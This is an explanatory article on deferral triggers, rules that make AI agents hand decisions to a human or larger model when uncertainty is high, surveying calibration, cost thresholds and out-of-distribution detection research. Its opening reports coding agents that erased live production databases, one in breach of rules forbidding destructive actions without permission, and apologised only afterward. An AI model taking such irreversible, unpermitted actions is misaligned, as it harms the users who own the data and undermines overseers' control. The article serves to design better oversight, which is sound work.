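# Using epistemic uncertainty to trigger deference in frontier-scale models and agents

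## What a deferral trigger is and what it has to do

A deferral trigger is a rule for deciding when an AI system should stop and leave a decision to somebody else. The rule computes a score for the decision, most often an estimate of the model's uncertainty, and hands the decision over when the score crosses a threshold. Researchers call the handover deference, and the person or system that then decides is the mentor. Triggers matter most for agents, which are language models that work through a task by issuing commands, reading the results and issuing more, often with nobody watching each step. It is an open question whether uncertainty estimates are good enough to trigger deference in frontier-scale models, meaning models near the largest and most capable of their time, pretrained on web-scale data.

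### An example: the wrong database

On 28 July 2026 a coding agent erased the database behind a developer's website. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1676* (2026), the agent ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and was repairing the schema (the definition of the tables) of a personal project. The developer had given it access to the live database. The agent ran a command from Prisma, a database toolkit, that needs a disposable "shadow" database, and it supplied the live database's address instead. *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database* (Madden, 2026) explains that Prisma empties the shadow database at the start of every run without asking for confirmation. The command erased all 22 tables. A few minutes later the agent wrote that it had to stop and check for damage, according to *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* (Antipov,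 2026). The developer later recovered or rebuilt most of the content. This account rests on the developer's own Reddit post.

A deferral trigger is meant to stop an agent before it does damage, whereas here the stop came afterwards. The trigger can be applied at every step of the agent's trajectory, which is the full sequence of its reasoning, actions and observations on one task. The agent proposes a command, the trigger scores it, and the command either runs or goes to a mentor. In this case the mentor is the developer, who could have said whose address that was. *ReDAct* (2026) describes a version in which the mentor is another model. A small model proposes each action, the system computes an uncertainty score from the probabilities the small model assigned to its own output, and a larger model takes over the step if the score is at or above a threshold.

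There are simpler safeguards. Antipov recommends manual confirmation before any command that changes a schema or deletes data. This requires no estimate of uncertainty, but somebody has to foresee every dangerous command, and an agent with a hundred legitimate migrations to run would have to stop for each one. Written instructions are weaker still, because the model that makes the mistake also decides whether to ask for permission. In April 2026 an agent in the coding tool Cursor deleted the database of PocketOS, a company that makes software for car rental businesses. *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database — Then Apologized* (Mallett, 2026) reports that the agent's rules forbade destructive actions without explicit permission. Afterwards the agent wrote that it should have asked first. A deferral trigger instead makes the agent ask when a measured uncertainty score is high, which helps only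 if the score is high before a mistake. No such score is on record for the July session, and the model's probabilities may have shown nothing unusual.

### Epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty

Epistemic uncertainty comes from what the model has failed to learn, and more data or capacity could reduce it. A model that has never learned what Prisma does to a shadow database has this kind of uncertainty, and a page of documentation would resolve it. Aleatoric uncertainty remains however much the model learns, because the same input can lead to different outcomes. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) gives the example of a fair coin, where no amount of training data will support a better forecast of heads than 50%.

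A single number can hide the difference. Suppose that two models fit the training data equally well. If both put heads at 50%, the pooled forecast is 50% and all of the uncertainty is aleatoric. If one puts heads at 0% and the other at 100%, the pooled forecast is again 50%, but finding out which model is right would remove the uncertainty entirely, so it is epistemic. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, give the standard formula in terms of entropy, a measure of how spread out a set of probabilities is:

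total entropy of the pooled forecast = average entropy of the individual models + mutual information between the answer and the choice of model

The first term on the right is aleatoric uncertainty and the second is epistemic. The total is 1 bit for both pairs of models, all of it aleatoric for the pair that agrees and all of it epistemic for the pair that disagrees. A deployed language model is one set of weights, so its epistemic term is zero by construction. Estimating epistemic uncertainty therefore requires a substitute, such as disagreement within an ensemble.

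The distinction matters for deferral because a mentor who knows more can fill a gap in the model's knowledge but can't predict a random outcome such as a coin toss. Lin and colleagues pair each kind of uncertainty with its own response. The model asks a clarifying question when the user's request is ambiguous, and retrieves information or defers when it lacks a fact.

Researchers dispute whether the division between epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty suits language models. *Position* (Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci, 2025) describes seven schools of thought with conflicting definitions. Suppose only two models of a coin are still in the running, one putting heads at 0% and the other at 100%. Epistemic uncertainty is then as high as possible if it is measured by how much the models disagree, but close to zero if it is measured by how many remain. The uncertainty in a vague request is also irreducible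 for a system that must answer at once, but reducible for one that can ask what the user meant. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2025) starts from a similar observation but keeps the terms. It defines epistemic uncertainty as whatever uncertainty an experiment can reduce, since even a coin toss becomes more predictable to someone who knows the coin's exact physical state. *The Origins of Stochasticity* (2026) finds the division too crude for language models but possibly useful as a foundation. Someone building a trigger can leave much of this dispute unresolved, since the practical question is whether the mentor's answer would settle the matter.

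### When asking is worth its cost

Questions take up people's time, and an agent that always asks saves nobody any work. Let p be the probability that a proposed action is wrong, C the cost of the error and c the cost of asking. Acting costs p × C on average and asking costs c, so the agent should defer when

p × C > c, or equivalently p > c / C.

If an error costs 100 and a question costs 2, the agent should ask when the chance of error is above 2%. A command with a 1% chance of error has an expected cost of 1, so the agent should run it. At 5%, the expected cost is 5, so the agent should ask. *Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) states the same rule as a required accuracy of 1 − c/C, where c is the cost of a question and C is the cost of an error. Here that is 98%. The paper proves that this threshold gives a lower expected cost than any other if the probabilities are accurate.

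C varies by action. It is almost zero for reading the wrong file. If C is 10,000 for losing the tables, the threshold for the migration command drops to 0.02%, or one error in 5,000. A builder would need many thousands of logged cases to check that errors occur about that often when a model estimates a 0.02% chance of one.

The rule also assumes a mentor who is always right. *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* (2026) derives the best policy for the case where the person can err and asking carries no penalty, which is to defer whenever the person is more likely to be right than the model. Combining the two rules gives an expected loss from asking of c + m × C, where m is the mentor's probability of error, so the agent should defer only when p > m + c/C. In the example, a mentor error rate of 3% raises the threshold from 2% to 5%.

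Language models apply very different thresholds when left to choose their own. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju gave eight models, the largest open-weight ones with about 400 billion parameters, cases from recorded human decisions such as loan approvals and hotel cancellations. They told each model how accurate a simple prediction rule had been on similar cases, then let it act or escalate. GPT-5-mini escalated half the time when that accuracy was about 53%, and GPT-5-nano did so when it was about 91%. Under the cost rule, this means GPT-5-mini treated an error as about two times as bad as a question and GPT-5-nano as about eleven times as bad, compared with fifty times in the worked example.

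### Calibration, ranking and false alarms

A score is calibrated when its probabilities match observed frequencies, so that of all the actions it assigns a 2% chance of error, about 2 in 100 turn out wrong. The cost rule needs a calibrated score because it compares the score with a fixed number.

Suppose three commands have true chances of error of 0.1%, 1% and 10%, and an error is 50 times as bad as a question. The agent should ask only when the chance of error exceeds 2%, so only the third command warrants a question. A score that assigns them 5%, 20% and 60% ranks them correctly, but the agent asks every time because all three values are above the threshold. A score that assigns 0.01%, 0.1% and 1% also ranks them correctly, but the agent never asks. A ranking is enough if a mentor has time for exactly ten questions a day, because those can go to the ten riskiest actions. But it doesn't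 show whether even the riskiest action is risky enough to justify a question. A builder can correct for this by comparing the scores with the outcomes of past actions and moving the threshold, but that is a form of calibration, and it works only while new cases resemble the old ones.

Bias in the probabilities directly increases losses. If a model must be 98% accurate to act but overstates its accuracy by 5 points, it keeps acting until its true accuracy falls to 93%, where the expected loss is 7 from acting and 2 from asking. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju also inferred what accuracy each model was implicitly assuming from how often it escalated when it had no outside information. The assumed accuracy was too high in 66% of 304 combinations of model and condition. Averages can hide this bias. GPT-5-mini's assumed accuracy averaged 80% against a real 78%, but it ranged from 38 points too low on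 one group of loan decisions to 27 points too high on one group of comments that the model had to judge for toxicity.

Calibration alone is not enough either. If 5% of all actions go wrong, a score that assigns 5% to every action is perfectly calibrated but gives no information about which ones to check. Lin and colleagues make this point about constant scores in general. The usual measure of how well a score separates errors from successes is AUROC, the probability that it ranks a random positive case (here an error) above a random negative one. Suppose that two failed actions scored 0.9 and 0.4, and three successful ones scored 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The failure has the higher score in five of the six possible pairs of a failure and a success, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. *Uncertainty Quantification in LLM Agents* (Oh, Park and colleagues, 2026) tested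 three common scores on simulated customer-service tasks, with GPT-4.1 and the open-weight model Kimi-K2.5 as agents. The scores predicted which tasks would fail with an AUROC between 0.47 and 0.69, which ranges from no better than chance to modestly useful.

Once the builder has fixed a threshold, the burden on the mentor depends largely on the false-trigger rate, which is how often the trigger fires in cases that would have succeeded. Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions, of which 20 would go wrong, and the trigger catches 16 of them with a false-trigger rate of 10%. Because the other 980 actions are sound, that rate produces 98 needless questions, about six for every useful one. The trigger is still worth using. If each question counts as a loss of 2 and each missed error as a loss of 100, the 114 questions and 4 missed errors add up to a loss of 628, compared with 2,000 for either never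 asking or always asking.

### Where the idea came from

Lin and colleagues trace the statistical work on deferral to Chow's 1970 rejection rule, under which a classifier declines to answer when its confidence is too low, and to later work on "learning to defer", which also considers the error rate of the expert who receives the case. In AI safety, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper by Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and colleagues, listed as a research problem how a system could recognise that its surroundings differ from those it was trained in, and considered asking people for help as one response. The concern was that a system in unfamiliar surroundings may perform badly while its confidence stays high. In 2020 Michael Cohen and Marcus Hutter described an agent that plans for the worst case among the models of the world it still finds plausible, and that may leave any decision to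 a mentor, either a human or a policy already known to be safe. Such designs have formal guarantees, but under assumptions that a language model does not obviously meet. They also reason over an explicit set of hypotheses about the world, which a pretrained language model does not supply, so the builder of a trigger has to find some other score.

### Four tests for a trigger

Whatever the score, a trigger for a frontier-scale agent has to pass four tests.

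1. The score rises before errors. It has to be higher for actions that will go wrong than for the rest, and it has to be higher while the action is still a proposal. If the model makes an error with ordinary-looking probabilities, a trigger that reads only those probabilities will let it through.

2. It does so at scale. Much of the evidence comes from open-weight models smaller than the strongest systems, and a signal found in a small model may fade in a large one. It may also be out of reach: Oh and colleagues note that most frontier models do not consistently provide the output probabilities on which many scores depend.

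3. It works during a trajectory. An agent's earlier output becomes part of its later input, so an early mistake can distort the scores that follow it. Small rates also accumulate. With a false-trigger rate of 10% at each step, and steps independent of one another, the trigger would interrupt 99.5% of the fifty-step trajectories that were going to succeed.

4. Acting on it improves outcomes. The relevant quantity is what Lin and colleagues call intervention advantage, the gain from stepping in now over letting the agent continue. A trigger can predict failure well and still offer no such gain, because the mentor does no better than the agent or because the tables are already gone.

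## Deciding which errors to catch when few inputs are new

An obvious trigger is a novelty alarm, which makes the model defer whenever an input looks unlike its training data. The main concern about this design rests on three premises.

1. Pretraining covers so much of the web that most inputs an agent meets resemble something in the training data.
2. Agents still make mistakes on inputs that resemble the training data.
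3. A novelty alarm fires only on inputs that do not.

The premises show that a novelty alarm misses some errors, but they don't support the conclusion that it misses most. Whether it does depends on what share of the errors occur on familiar inputs.

| | The action is right | The action is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar input | The agent adds a column to a test database with a standard command. | The agent runs a standard command but points it at the live database. |
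| Unfamiliar input | The agent reads the manual of a company's private tool and uses the tool correctly. | The agent guesses at the private tool's options and deletes the wrong records. |

A novelty alarm fires on every case in the bottom row, including the one where the agent has read the manual and needs no help. It doesn't fire on any case in the top row, including the command aimed at the live database. The July 2026 accident probably belongs at the top right. Prisma's documentation is public, so the model had probably seen many commands like the one it ran, although nobody outside Anthropic can check. Epistemic uncertainty can be high even when a command looks familiar, because the model may lack a crucial fact about it.

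### A worked example

In a hypothetical example, an agent takes 10,000 steps. Of these, 200 (2%) are unfamiliar and go wrong 30% of the time, which makes 60 errors. The other 9,800 are familiar and go wrong 3% of the time, which makes 294 errors. A perfect novelty detector flags all 200 unfamiliar steps and no others, so it catches 60 of the 354 errors, or 17%.

In general, if u is the share of steps that are unfamiliar, e₁ the error rate on those steps and e₀ the error rate on familiar ones,

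share of errors caught = u × e₁ / (u × e₁ + (1 − u) × e₀).

The table changes one number at a time.

| Change to the example | Share of errors caught |
|---|---|
| None | 17% |
| Every unfamiliar step goes wrong (e₁ = 100%) | 40% |
| 9.1% of steps are unfamiliar | 50% |
| The error rate on familiar steps is 0.6% | about 50% |
| The error rate on familiar steps is 0.1% | 86% |

A higher error rate on unfamiliar steps can't reverse the conclusion by itself, because there are too few of those steps. The conclusion can reverse if unfamiliar steps become more common or the agent becomes more reliable on familiar ones. The argument may therefore weaken as models improve. If routine mistakes decline faster than mistakes in unfamiliar situations, a novelty alarm will be able to detect a growing share of the remaining errors.

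The severity of errors matters as well as their number. If an error on an unfamiliar step does about five times as much harm as one on a familiar step, the 60 errors the detector catches account for half of the total harm.

A novelty alarm that catches 17% of errors can still be worth running. Suppose an error costs 20, a question costs 2 and the mentor is always right. The cost rule then sets the threshold at 10%, so the agent should ask on unfamiliar steps but not on familiar ones. Never asking costs 7,080, asking on unfamiliar steps costs 6,280, and always asking costs 20,000. If an error costs 100 instead, the threshold falls to 2%, and even familiar steps exceed it. Always asking then costs least, at 20,000 compared with 29,800 for the alarm. In both cases, most of the cost of relying on the alarm comes from the 294 errors on familiar steps. Only a score that separates those errors from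 the other 9,506 familiar steps can reduce that cost without many more questions.

### Robust models or familiar tests

The best evidence on the first premise comes from computer vision, because researchers can search some of the image collections that vision models train on. For years they tested robustness with ImageNet-C, a set of photographs from the large labelled collection ImageNet with blur, noise and similar damage added. Models trained only on clean ImageNet photographs had not seen such damage. In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) searched LAION-400M, a public set of captioned images from the web, and easily found pictures with the same kinds of damage. A model may therefore score well on ImageNet-C because it copes with new inputs, or only because it was trained on similar ones.

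Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (*In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, 2024) separated the two explanations by controlling what the model saw in training. They wanted a web-scale training set with no renditions, such as sketches, paintings and clip art. They labelled 19,000 web images and 12,000 test images by hand, trained classifiers to tell natural images from renditions, and ran the classifiers on about 200 million LAION images. They tuned the classifiers so that 98% of the images classified as natural were natural, which left 57 million images. They then trained CLIP, a model that matches images with captions, from scratch on this set and on a random LAION sample of the same size.

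The two models were about equally accurate on natural images. The one trained without renditions got 39.7% right, and the other got 37.0%. On renditions, the model trained without them scored 17.8% and the other scored 39.6%. Replacing 13 million of the natural images with renditions raised accuracy on renditions to 40.8%. On most rendition tests, the model trained without renditions was about 0.4 times as accurate as the other, and this ratio barely changed as the training set grew from 4 million to 57 million images. Mayilvahanan and colleagues conclude that training on web-scale data only appears to make models generalise to new domains. They expect the result to hold for larger training sets, but they are extrapolating from one fairly small architecture.

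The study also showed that a common check, searching the training data for copies of test items, can find none even when the model has seen millions of items of the same kind. Earlier work had removed near-copies of test images from CLIP's training data and found that the model still did well, which suggested real generalisation, but at least 6.4% of the pruned training set still consisted of renditions.

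Li and colleagues instead made images that hardly exist on the web. They rebuilt photographs as mosaics of other pictures, broke them into bent vertical lines, shifted their colours and segments, covered them with shapes or stickers, or altered their brightness in a checkerboard pattern. Each distortion has five strengths, and the task is to pick one of 16 classes. They tested 58 vision models on more than 130,000 images, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro on a subset, and 19 people in a laboratory. One very large vision model, pretrained on LAION's two-billion-image set, scored 99.8% on undistorted photographs, but its accuracy on distorted ones ranged from 24.6% with stickers to 88.2% with the checkerboard. Training on the same distortions raised these figures to 67.4% and 97.8%, so a large part of its uncertainty had been epistemic, although it probably learned some cues that no person would use.

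The comparison with people complicates the case for deferring on novel inputs. The best models matched or beat the best human observers overall, and beat them by a wide margin on the stickers, the shapes and the checkerboard. Sending those images to a person because they were novel would have made the results worse. The people had only 2.5 seconds to view each image. A mentor with more time might do better, but inputs that are unfamiliar to the model may also be unfamiliar to the mentor.

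In *At the Edge of Understanding*, Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026) report comparable figures for language. They added single-character typos to the questions in MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge. With typos in 5% of the words, the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-4o mini fell from 82.1% to 74.9%. GPT-5-thinking-nano's accuracy fell from 91.3% to 86.5%, even though its written reasoning usually suggested that it had detected the typo. The next table applies the formula to published error rates and assumes, as in the worked example, that 2% of inputs are unfamiliar.

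| Model and inputs | Error rate, familiar | Error rate, unfamiliar | Share of errors caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini, clean questions and questions with typos | 17.9% | 25.2% | 3% |
| CLIP trained without renditions, natural images and renditions | 60.3% | 82.2% | 3% |
| Large vision model, clean photographs and LAION-C distortions | 0.2% | 42.8% | 81% |

Most of the spread comes from differences in the error rate on familiar inputs. The large vision model almost never fails on clean photographs, so it makes nearly all of its errors on strange ones. GPT-4o mini gets more than one in six clean questions wrong, so a perfect typo detector would find almost none of its errors. Agents on difficult tasks are probably closer to GPT-4o mini, but none of these figures was measured on an agent's steps, and all of the models are weaker than the best models of late 2026. The 81% is also partly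 a result of the test's design, because Li and colleagues tuned the strongest distortions until either people or a mid-sized model could only guess.

### Deciding what counts as new

An input is out-of-distribution (OOD) if it comes from a different distribution than a stated reference distribution. Nobody can apply this definition until the reference is stated, and even then it can be hard to apply.

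It can be hard to tell whether an input is new to a pretrained model, as a dispute about image detectors shows. Researchers had reported in several papers that Vision Transformers pretrained on the roughly 22,000 classes of ImageNet-21K were very good at spotting unfamiliar images. They had fine-tuned the models on one of two standard sets of small images, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and used the other as the unfamiliar set. Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2022) objected in *Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings* that more than 1,000 ImageNet-21K classes overlap with CIFAR-10, so the models had already seen the supposedly unfamiliar objects during pretraining. In their conference slides, they call such a test invalid.

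They built a replacement called Species, which has over 700,000 images of more than a thousand species from the iNaturalist website. They chose species that are not ImageNet-21K classes, including fungi, fish, and protozoa. On these images, the standard confidence score did little better than chance for all three model designs they tried, including Vision Transformers.

Species has the same flaw. Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (2023), in *In or Out?*, inspected 400 random images from it and found that 57% of the clear cases showed an object from ImageNet-1K, a thousand-class subset of ImageNet-21K. The largest group in Species is fungi, and ImageNet-1K has a class for mushrooms. A good detector recognises the mushroom and treats the image as familiar, which the benchmark counts as a mistake. More than 85% of one strong detector's apparent mistakes on Species were on images that did contain a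 known object. Bitterwolf and colleagues then checked 5,879 images one by one to make a clean test set, and took more than half of its classes from Species. The near-chance result on the original Species images is therefore too pessimistic, though the objection to the CIFAR tests stands.

All of this work concerned collections with an explicit list of classes, which a web-scale text corpus lacks. Suresh and colleagues acknowledge that true OOD sets are hard to define for heavily pretrained language models. For a clearer case, they trained a 25-million-parameter model from scratch on simple synthetic stories that should contain no typos, so that any typo would be new to it. Because the web is full of typos, the ones they put into MMLU questions may have been hard for GPT-4o mini without being new to it.

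Some researchers respond that the boundary has blurred. Shaheen and Mendelson (2026), in *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions*, take this view of models trained on broad web data and use the deployed agent's scope as the reference instead. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Your Finetuned Large Language Model is Already a Powerful Out-of-distribution Detector*, likewise argue that the meaning of "in-distribution" needs revisiting now that developers fine-tune a general model instead of training one from scratch. The CLIP experiments, however, show that a boundary still exists and that accuracy falls steeply across it, although only people who can control or search the training data can see it.

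These views are compatible because one is about what a builder can observe and the other is about what happens to a model beyond its data. In the worked example, a blurred boundary means u is small, and a steep fall means e₁ is high. Even if e₁ were 100%, the alarm would catch only 40% of the errors. The CLIP result therefore justifies the novelty alarm only if new inputs are more common in deployment than the example assumes, or if errors on them are much more harmful.

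New inputs may well be more common for agents. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that a model can look robust because a benchmark resembles its pretraining data, then fail when the goals, the interaction protocol or a hidden assumption changes. For example, an agent may receive an ordinary request but have to use tools that work differently from any it has learned. The survey *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) says that language models handle mild shifts fairly well but can fail abruptly under severe ones, such as a switch to another language or to highly specialised jargon.

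### How far language tasks are from the training data

For text, researchers have begun to measure distance directly. Kim, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data*, compare word frequencies in a training corpus with word frequencies in a benchmark. If Q(w) is the frequency of word w in the benchmark and P(w) its frequency in the corpus, their distance is

−Σ Q(w) log₂ P(w), summed over the words in the benchmark.

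If a benchmark consists of two words used equally often, and each makes up a quarter of the corpus, the distance is 2 bits. If one makes up half of the corpus and the other 1/32, the distance is 3 bits, even though the corpus still contains both words.

Kim and colleagues trained models of up to 3.4 billion parameters from scratch on four public web corpora and tested them on ten benchmarks. The corpora covered almost all of the benchmarks' vocabulary, so by that crude measure hardly anything was new. Still, on each benchmark, models trained on closer corpora scored higher. In another experiment, they discarded the documents furthest from seven chosen benchmarks while keeping the amount of training fixed. For one corpus, each one-bit reduction in distance was associated with a gain of about 14 percentage points on those seven, but there was no consistent gain on four others.

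Copied test items probably don't explain this. The researchers searched samples of up to a million documents per corpus for runs of 13 words shared with benchmark items. For nine of the twelve benchmarks, under 0.3% of items had a match. But training data can include the same kind of problem without containing copies of the test items, as the CLIP study showed for images.

The main lesson for a trigger is that familiarity in language comes in degrees. A trigger that responds only to words the model has never seen would almost never fire, and one based on distance needs someone to choose a cut-off. The measure also predicts a model's average accuracy on a whole benchmark, but not which items the model will get wrong. It ignores word order and which facts occur together, and it failed to rank corpora correctly on tests of grammar, arithmetic and languages other than English.

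Other measures use longer stretches of text. *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* (2025) describes one that finds, for each word or word fragment, the longest preceding context that also occurs in the corpus. It then compares how often the fragment follows that context in the corpus with the probability the model gives it, and measures how closely the two rankings agree. *Generalization v.s. Memorization* (2024) used measures of this kind and found that models followed corpus frequencies strongly on trivia questions but not in translation. Translation improved when the corpus held more relevant text, but not because the model reproduced that text's statistics. Rarity in the corpus may therefore be a useful warning that a model has a fact wrong, but a much weaker warning that it has misapplied a skill. Choosing the right database address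 for a command seems to require both recalling facts and applying a skill.

### Four reference distributions

A builder can measure novelty against at least four reference distributions, and most builders can check only two of them.

| Reference distribution | An input is new if | Can a builder check without the training data? |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining corpus | it resembles nothing in the text the model first learned from | No, except through indirect estimates |
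| Post-training data | it is unlike the instructions, ratings and practice tasks used after pretraining | No, unless the builder did the fine-tuning |
| Deployed task | it is unlike the work the agent is there to do | Yes, from example requests and logs |
| Trajectory so far | it breaks with the earlier steps of the same run | Yes, from the record of the run |

The argument at the start of this section assumes that the pretraining corpus is the reference for deciding which inputs are new. Developers of frontier models rarely publish that corpus, and having it would not be enough to identify the new inputs. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) found it intractable to compare every pretraining document with every benchmark example, and trained a classifier to predict the similarities instead. *OODBench* (2026), which tests models that handle both images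 and text, estimates the overlap between its unusual images and the training data of open models. For closed models, it relies on a separate, indirect argument.

Post-training data is a much narrower reference, and arguably a better one for high-stakes decisions. The forum post *Broadening the training set for alignment* argues that dividing inputs into "in" and "out" is too coarse, because it matters how far out an input is and in which direction. Its example is a network that learns to recognise forks with three and five tines. A four-tined fork is new but surrounded by training examples. A six-tined fork lies beyond them in one respect, and a two-tined wooden fork seen from below through a glass table lies beyond them in several. By the same reasoning, a user's request that a model copy its own weights to another server may resemble thousands of pretraining stories about AI systems escaping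 control, yet be new relative to post-training data that contains few or no examples of how to respond.

A builder who fine-tunes a model has this second kind of data. Zhang and colleagues treat the fine-tuning data as the reference and the original model as a stand-in for human language in general. For a model fine-tuned on legal documents, a text counts as new if the probability the original model gives it is high compared with the probability the fine-tuned model gives it. They tested models with up to 13 billion parameters.

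The deployed task is the easiest reference to obtain. Shaheen and Mendelson learn what in-scope requests look like from examples of such requests alone, and flag whatever departs from them. Their largest model has 9 billion parameters. This reference is weak because an agent can go badly wrong within its scope, as when a migration agent botches a database migration.

Comparing each action with the run so far can reveal changes that the other references miss. Suppose an agent has worked on a test database for 200 steps and then issues an ordinary command against the live one. The command is familiar from pretraining and within the agent's scope, but it is the first in the run to touch live data. But if the run has already gone wrong, this comparison can make the next wrong step look normal.

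Suppose the agent again makes 354 errors in 10,000 steps, but novelty is now measured against the builder's logs. By that measure, 1,000 steps are new, and 20% of those go wrong. A perfect detector of new steps now catches 200 errors, or 56%, but asks 1,000 questions instead of 200. Flagging 1,000 steps at random would catch about 35 errors. The detector does better because new steps are riskier than the other 9,000, which go wrong only 1.7% of the time.

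### Finding the split in an agent's own record

A builder can estimate these numbers from a sample of past failures by recording how much damage each one did and whether the step was new relative to the logs or to the earlier trajectory. The share of the damage that came from failures on new steps is the most that a novelty alarm using the same reference could prevent. Small samples give only a rough estimate. If 17 of 100 failures were on new steps, the true share of such failures could plausibly be anywhere from 11% to 26%.

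The estimate may also overstate how well the alarm works. People tend to look harder at unusual steps, so a log probably misses more of the failures that looked routine. Checking a random sample of steps, whether or not anybody complained, avoids this bias but takes far more work. At the error rate in the worked example, a reviewer would have to examine about 2,800 steps to find 100 failures.

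## Detecting unfamiliar inputs with a pretrained model

The examples in the previous section assumed a perfect novelty detector. A real detector has to compute its score from numbers the model already produces. Large-scale pretraining has improved these detectors so much that some almost always recognise a change of topic. But recognising a change of topic is a different task from predicting errors, which is what a deferral trigger has to do.

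### Three basic scores

The simplest score is the maximum softmax probability. A classifier computes a number called a logit for each class. The softmax function exponentiates the logits and divides each result by the sum of the results, which gives probabilities that add up to 1. If the logits for cat, dog and truck are 2, 1 and 0, the probabilities are 67%, 24% and 9%, and the score is 0.67. The detector flags an input when the score is low, which means no class stands out. It can miss unfamiliar inputs because the classifier has to divide all of its probability among the classes on its list, so a picture of an airplane can still score 0.99 as a truck.

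The Mahalanobis distance uses the network's features instead, which are the numbers it computes just before its output layer. It measures how far the features of a new input lie from those of familiar examples. Plain distance would be misleading because some features vary much more than others, so the formula scales each difference by the usual variation:

D(z) = (z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ)

Here z is the list of features for the new input, μ is the average list for familiar examples, and Σ is their covariance matrix, which records how much each feature varies and how the features vary together. Suppose two unrelated features have variances of 100 and 1. An input 10 units from the average in the first feature scores 10²/100 = 1, which is ordinary, but an input only 5 units from the average in the second scores 5²/1 = 25, which is extreme. The usual version computes a separate average for each class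 and takes the smallest distance, so it needs labelled examples. A label-free version uses one average for all examples, so a builder can fit it to a log of past requests.

For a language model, another obvious score is the probability that the model assigns to the whole text, but this can fail badly. Zhang and colleagues tested it on Llama 2 models, with long newsgroup posts as the familiar texts and short film-review sentences as the unfamiliar ones. The AUROC was about 0.01, so the score ranked nearly every pair the wrong way round. Each additional word multiplies a text's probability by a number below 1, which makes long texts look improbable whatever they are about. Their remedy is the comparison from the previous section between the base model and a version fine-tuned on familiar texts, known as the likelihood ratio:

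S(x) = p_base(x) / p_fine-tuned(x)

Suppose that a long familiar post has a probability of e⁻²⁰⁰ under the base model and e⁻¹⁵⁰ under the fine-tuned one, while a short unfamiliar sentence has e⁻³⁰ and e⁻³⁵. By raw probability, the short sentence looks more familiar. The ratio of base to fine-tuned probability is e⁻⁵⁰ for the post and e⁵ for the sentence, which correctly ranks the sentence as less familiar. On the newsgroup test, the ratio had an AUROC of 1.000.

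The ratio uses the base model to represent unfamiliar text, and it does worse when the base model represents that text poorly. Spam text messages often contain deliberate misspellings, and on these the ratio had an AUROC of 0.81 with the 13-billion-parameter model, compared with 0.96 for raw probability. The ratio also did badly on short questions. For a model fine-tuned on mathematics, the ratio for the question alone had an AUROC of 0.21 at telling competition problems from general reading-comprehension questions. When Zhang and colleagues let the model answer and computed the ratio for its answer given the question, the AUROC rose to 0.74. One answer, to a question about whether the United States has nuclear power plants, was a string of pointless arithmetic. For a legal chatbot, however, scoring the answer given the question cut the AUROC on one test from 0.92 to 0.005. Only the ratio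 for the answer on its own stayed above 0.5 in every test. An agent's trigger can therefore score the proposed command as well as the request, but the builder has to check which combination works for the task.

### Near and far

Researchers call inputs far-OOD when they come from a different domain than the familiar examples. Near-OOD inputs come from the same domain but belong to a class missing from those examples. For a model that classifies the photographs in CIFAR-100, pictures of house numbers are far-OOD, and the animals and vehicles in CIFAR-10 are near-OOD. For a bank's assistant that has only handled transfers, a trivia question about astronauts is far-OOD, and a question about an account balance is near-OOD.

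In the experiments below, the reference distribution is nearly always the task's own data. An input can therefore count as unfamiliar even if the pretraining corpus contains thousands like it.

### What pretraining changed between 2020 and 2023

The early results are now mainly of historical interest, but they established that pretraining helps. In *Pretrained Transformers Improve Out-of-Distribution Robustness*, Hendrycks, Liu and colleagues (2020) trained classifiers to tell positive film reviews from negative ones, then compared their maximum softmax probabilities on new reviews with those on text from five unrelated datasets. Older designs had average AUROCs between 0.49 and 0.73. One that only counted words scored 0.17 on newsgroup posts, because it tended to assign them higher maximum probabilities than film reviews. Pretrained transformers such as BERT, with a few hundred million parameters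 at most, averaged between 0.83 and 0.89. Detection was still poor, since even the best model had to flag about 30% of the film reviews to catch 95% of the unrelated texts.

In *Exploring the Limits of Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Fort, Ren and Lakshminarayanan (2021) studied near-OOD inputs, which are unfamiliar but similar to the training data. They took a Vision Transformer of about 100 million parameters, pretrained on ImageNet-21K, and fine-tuned it on CIFAR-100. They then used the Mahalanobis distance to detect CIFAR-10 images as unfamiliar and reached an AUROC of 0.96, up from a previous best of 0.85. The researchers also tried the task themselves and scored about 0.96. For detecting DNA sequences from unfamiliar classes of bacteria, a small transformer pretrained on DNA raised the best AUROC from 0.66 to 0.77.

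In both cases, the pretraining data included examples similar to the unfamiliar inputs. ImageNet-21K overlaps with CIFAR-10, and the DNA model's pretraining data contained unlabelled sequences from bacteria outside the ten familiar classes, though none from the classes in the final test.

Fort and colleagues also showed that detection is much easier when someone can specify what to look for. Given only the names of the CIFAR-100 classes, CLIP, a model that matches images with captions, separated CIFAR-100 images from CIFAR-10 images with an AUROC of 0.69. Adding the names of the CIFAR-10 classes raised this to 0.95, with no example images. Similarly, a builder who can list the kinds of request an agent should hand over has an easier problem than one who wants to catch anything new.

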